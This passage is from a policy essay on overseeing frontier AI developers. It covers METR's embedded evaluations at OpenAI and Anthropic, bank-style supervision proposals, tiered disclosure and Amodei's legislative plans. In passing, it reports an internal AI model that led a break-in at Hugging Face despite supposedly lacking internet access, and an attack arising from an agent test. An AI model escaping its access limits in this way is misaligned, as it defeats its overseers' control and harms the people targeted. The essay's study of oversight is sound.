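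"Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, since almost any bad result might drive customers away. The evaluators' statement about redactions is an important safeguard because readers at least learn that something important is missing. Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause, which would let a company block a report but not hide that a review took place. Readers would probably assume the worst about a blocked report. That might deter companies from using the clause, but it would also make them more reluctant to agree to a review when they expect bad news.

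Neither early assessment fully met the recommended standard. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

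METR included its Anthropic findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR acknowledged it had not designed the exercise to provide "robust accountability". METR also left out some context without marking each omission.

### Dependence, legal risk and small teams

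Embedded evaluators, like the government institutes that test models by agreement, have a reason to avoid offending the companies they evaluate. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators after future incidents. This concern affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Readers therefore can't be sure how a fully independent investigator would have written the report.

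Companies could reduce this dependence by agreeing in advance to give evaluators continuous access, so that they wouldn't need a new invitation after each incident. Charnock and colleagues recommend this, along with conflict-of-interest disclosures and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a company they have assessed or its competitors. But a company can still decline to renew a voluntary arrangement.

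Embedded assessments also create legal risks for developers. A federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that hosts evaluators might similarly have to give their notes on its failures to people who are suing it, a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and advance plans for responding to court orders, but admit that developers will have to accept much of the risk because assessments are meant to find problems. Employees may also say less when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

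The teams are small for the amount of work. One person reviewed part of Anthropic's monitoring, and three people investigated an attack that came out of a test with tens of thousands of agents. Few organisations have the skills to do this work, and METR took part in both assessments. If it overlooks a kind of problem at one company, it may overlook it at another.

### What the companies have promised and done

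In September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, desks in its offices and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies including Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

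Anthropic began to carry out its promise on October 15. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

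OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

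Before it signed with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Outsiders will be able to judge access and resources from the evaluators' reports if the companies let evaluators describe both. To judge how much weight each company gives the findings, outsiders would also need to know what it did about them. Charnock and colleagues propose that every company publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest.

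## Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI were there by invitation. Using bank supervision as a model, several writers propose giving government officials similar access by law, along with the power to act on what they learn.

### Wide access and wide discretion

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that the law should bar companies from training models above a certain computing threshold unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings without first opening a formal investigation. At first, they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk,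 they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

With these powers, a supervisor who doubted a low score from a quick hacking test could ask the engineers why they had allowed only one attempt per task, order a longer test and delay the release until the results came in. The supervisor wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied or broken a rule.

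Wills prefers supervisory discretion to detailed rules because AI changes quickly. For example, a law might require developers to give a model ten attempts at each task. If models later performed best in teams of agents, a developer could comply by testing a single agent ten times and still badly underestimate the danger. A supervisor could ask for a better test the same week. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, and Wills thinks supervision would let officials watch for them without imposing rules that might prove unnecessary.

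Officials could use the same discretion to reward honesty. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $150 million, and officials have a 40% chance of discovering a capability that it conceals. If the law required a three-month delay in every case, honesty would cost $150 million, while concealment would have an expected cost of $60 million before any fine. If officials required only one month from a developer that came forward, honesty would cost $50 million, less than concealment. But the model might need three months of work to make it safe, no matter who discovered the problem, and the shorter delay would then encourage honesty at the expense of safety.

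In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets a strict test for supervision. It should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI passes. The argument is probably weakest on the last condition, because it is easier to show that fixed rules will fail than that supervisors will succeed.

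### Constant attention to a few companies

Michael Bennett builds on this proposal by arguing that supervision should be continuous and that each company should have its own team of supervisors. Companies can more easily game a report when they can predict what it will cover. If supervisors repeated the same five tests every year, a developer could carry out those five carefully and rush the rest. Inspections timed to product releases would also miss earlier problems, such as those that arose during OpenAI's internal hacking test.

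Supervisors would combine frequent reports, automatic data feeds and routine meetings with occasional detailed investigations, such as trying to repeat a surprising safety test. They wouldn't necessarily need to be based at the company. The OCC has tended to station examiners permanently at large American banks, while British supervisors generally have not. Bennett expects AI to be more like finance than nuclear power in this respect.

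This kind of oversight is expensive, so Bennett considers it practical only where accidents could be very harmful and there are few companies to supervise. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts between three and six American companies at the frontier of AI. Supervising five developers with teams of that size would take 75 to 100 people, two or three times as many as the European AI Office had in its evaluation unit when enforcement began.

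In a Wall Street Journal commentary, Wharton business school professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) also recommended bank supervision as the best model. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their main arguments. The professors think banks are too complex for written rules alone, too important to leave to the market and change too much for a single approval to be enough. Under their proposal, companies would pay fees to fund an AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure.

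The professors also write, "Banks share information with supervisors that they could never safely disclose publicly." That is true, although large banks have understated their risks to supervisors in confidence. Research on bank examinations provides better evidence for their model. According to a summary of two studies in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), examiners' ratings contain information that public data do not, and the ratings are more informative when examiners visit the bank or work nearby. Examinations also make banks recognize losses sooner. This suggests that inspections can improve what firms report, at least where firms and inspectors agree on how to measure a loss.

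### Watching the whole industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system to avoid repeating this mistake with AI. Developers' staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. Its officials would pass each report to the expert group responsible for that type of threat. A developer on its own would see only its own case, but officials could notice that the same trick had got around two developers' safeguards and warn the others.

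Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports and CAISI could assess them. Neither agency can currently require developers to report incidents, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

Officials would also calculate three measures for each model and demand stronger safeguards where the figures were worrying. One estimates how much damage the model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

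effective compute-at-risk = training computing × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations, with scores of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, would have a compute-at-risk of 4 × 10²⁶. If its developer argued the scores down to 0.5 and 0.2, the figure would fall to 10²⁶ without any change to the model.

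Mehta expects developers to try this, because banks have done the same with their risk estimates. The latest Basel rules don't let a bank's own models reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Under Mehta's proposal, trained evaluators would score AI models from standard tables, and both the standard figure and the developer's own would be disclosed so that outsiders could see the gap. But even a standard score can be badly wrong. The internal model that led the Hugging Face break-in was supposed to have no internet access, so an evaluator might have scored its reach close to zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach score for very capable models.

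Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access counts as 1, while an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2. 200 hours of independent testing would add 200 hours to the total with full access, but only 40 with public access. Developers would have a reason to give testers full access, since a low total leads to stricter requirements. But the measure doesn't reflect what the testers find, and a company could pad it with unproductive work. The third measure, an "alignment robustness score", tracks how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

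Mehta discusses where the comparison with banking fails. If a dangerous AI system spreads, no institution can rescue the industry as a central bank can rescue banks in a panic by lending to them. Investors also don't continuously reprice an AI developer's risk as they do a bank's. That may change as developers sell shares to the public, and a worrying safety report could then cause the kind of market reaction that Prescott feared would make weak banks less candid. Mehta also concedes that the ratios could give false assurance, because they look rigorous but rest on rough estimates.

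### Capture, scarce experts and leaks

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, is a particular danger for supervisors because they have so much discretion. Bennett writes that officials may go easy on a company that might later hire them, or may adopt the outlook of the impressive people they meet every day. Confidentiality makes both harder for outsiders to notice. Bennett lists Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once.

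The last of these looks especially useful for AI, since a team that had seen four developers' biology tests would notice if the fifth had made much less effort. A long waiting period is harder to recommend because it would deter some of the few people who understand the technology from joining an agency that already couldn't match the companies' salaries. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power would attract enough of them.

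An understaffed agency can have little power even when the law requires companies to cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Developers could therefore benefit from slow testing almost as much as from lenient testing. The institute notes that with only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

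*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Google has adopted the idea. Such a body could probably pay higher salaries than the government, but it would have to keep its members from influencing its decisions or reading one another's confidential reports.

Even a large team of supervisors couldn't read every test record, so it would depend on company staff to select and summarise much of the material. Staff could also keep some discussions off the record. Financial firms forbid employees to discuss business on personal messaging services, partly so that supervisors can read the messages, but colleagues can still talk in person. Bennett replies that a company caught hiding something would face a more intrusive investigation, and that every other kind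 of regulator has the same problem and less access. This is a good reason to prefer supervision to written reports alone, but it doesn't show that supervisors would catch a developer whose staff had quietly agreed not to run a test.

The critic at A Plebe's Site objects that the government can't protect valuable secrets from Chinese spies or from its own employees. Wills also expects an agency with access to developers' information to become a target for hackers. Bennett would have supervisors examine a model's internal workings at the company's offices instead of taking a copy. This would protect the model itself, but the supervisors' notes could still reveal a weakness in its safeguards.

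Bank supervisors can at least start from established measures of risk, whereas AI researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model is safe. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, since a fixed rule would probably choose the wrong measure. But without an agreed measure, it is hard for a developer to show that an official has treated it unfairly, or for the public to show that an official has been too lenient.

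Bank supervision has also failed despite its better measures. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that the three banks regulators closed in spring 2023 were the second-, third- and fourth-largest failures in American history by assets, unadjusted for inflation. Politicians can also weaken a supervisor without changing the law. Seru (2026), in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, warned in February that the Federal Reserve was cutting staff, making it harder to take enforcement action and relying more on data-driven tools. Politicians might weaken an AI supervisor in the same way if the president could remove its leaders, and more standardised data would bring back the predictability Bennett wants to avoid.

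### What publication would add

Publication would let many more people look for mistakes. Outsiders noticed the large gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the same model, and a small nonprofit noticed that OpenAI had not published the risk ratings it had promised. A supervisor with a few dozen staff might have missed either.

Bommasani and colleagues argued in their report for California that public information also helps customers choose between products and gives later lawmakers better evidence. To help catch false statements by companies, they recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside researchers legal protection, so that companies couldn't punish them for testing models.

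Public disclosure would also let people judge the regulator. Suppose a supervisor allows a release and criminals then use the model in a serious attack. If all the reports are secret, nobody outside can tell whether the developer hid the danger or the supervisor overlooked it. Mehta adds that officials might abuse their access, for instance by pressing a developer to help the intelligence services or punishing one that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta's suggested remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and published accounts of what data they have looked at.

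Charnock and colleagues point out a drawback of publication that bank economists have paid less attention to. If a company must publish whatever it finds about its own governance, its managers may avoid looking too closely. A company may also read about a competitor's weaker practices and decide that its own are good enough. They suggest that promising confidentiality could make some companies more willing to accept a thorough review.

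The proposals are less convincing on the point that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use later. That record matters only if somebody discovers the truth, which is hard without inside access by the proposals' own account.

### One figure for three audiences

Charnock and colleagues' split between public summaries and fuller confidential reports would apply, for example, to the share of a developer's internal computing that goes to running internal models. A rising share can indicate that the developer is automating more of its research. A model can also perform much better with more computing time, so outsiders who know only how much computing went into training it may underestimate it.

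Suppose a developer's staff used 20 million chip-hours to run models for internal work in November, of which internal models took 14 million, or 70%. In August the share was 50%. The three audiences might receive:

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The share has risen by about two-fifths since August |
| Independent evaluators, under a confidentiality agreement | The share rose from 50% to 70%, and how the developer calculated it |
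| The regulator | Chip-hours for each internal model and type of task, with access to the usage records |

Competitors would also read the public version, and a rise of two-fifths might push them to speed up almost as much as the exact figures would. The developer could instead say only that internal models used "a substantial share" of its computing, but that would be true of both August and November, so it would hide the change that outsiders most need to know about. Charnock and colleagues would keep the information from the public altogether where a summary would still encourage a race.

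The developer could also choose a flattering unit. Charnock and colleagues would accept chip-hours, arithmetic operations or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the internal models were larger and needed 3.5 times as much chip time per token, they could process 40% of the tokens while using 70% of the chip-hours, and the developer could accurately report either percentage. The suggested figure is also an average over the month before publication, so a developer that reported every three months could do its heaviest internal work in the two months the figure leaves out.

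A regulator with the usage records could detect both problems. It could then tell the public whether the summary was fair without revealing the figures behind it. If it did not, readers of the public version would have to rely on the developer's word, even though the government had the evidence to check it.

Charnock and colleagues would first ask for four disclosures, chosen because the benefits were large and the burden and risks small. Computing shares are not among them, but the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews is. Competitors would learn less from that proportion than from computing shares, so the developer could more easily publish it in full.

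### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

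In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic had described in more detail who should see what in June, when Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would make developers disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis:

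- The public would get each developer's safety framework, system cards for high-risk models and a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- An independent evaluator would review the developer's tests and risk reports and publish the review. Developers would describe their security measures publicly only in general terms, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains.
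- A federal agency would receive reports of serious security incidents within 15 days.

State officials would probably keep their own access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Amodei would also preserve people's right to sue developers for negligence, and a lawsuit can reveal internal documents that neither the public nor a regulator has seen.

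*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (The Patriot Post, 2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

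Some of the disclosure rules would cost Anthropic less than its rivals because it already publishes long risk reports and hosts evaluators. Reporting also costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If it cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 2% for one with $500 million. Mehta would reduce this advantage by scaling the requirements to a developer's size and its models' capabilities.

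Publication would expose the leading developer's methods to everyone trying to catch up, but it would also make favouritism harder to hide. If a large developer's reports went only to officials whom its staff met every week, competitors couldn't tell whether those officials were treating it more leniently. Under Anthropic's June framework, they could at least read the independent evaluator's review.

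The value of that review would depend on who chose the evaluator and who controlled the redactions. Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one. But Amodei would let companies remove commercially sensitive material from embedded evaluators' reports. That exception would be broad for a developer about to sell shares. A law that left both decisions to developers would suit Anthropic and its largest rivals.
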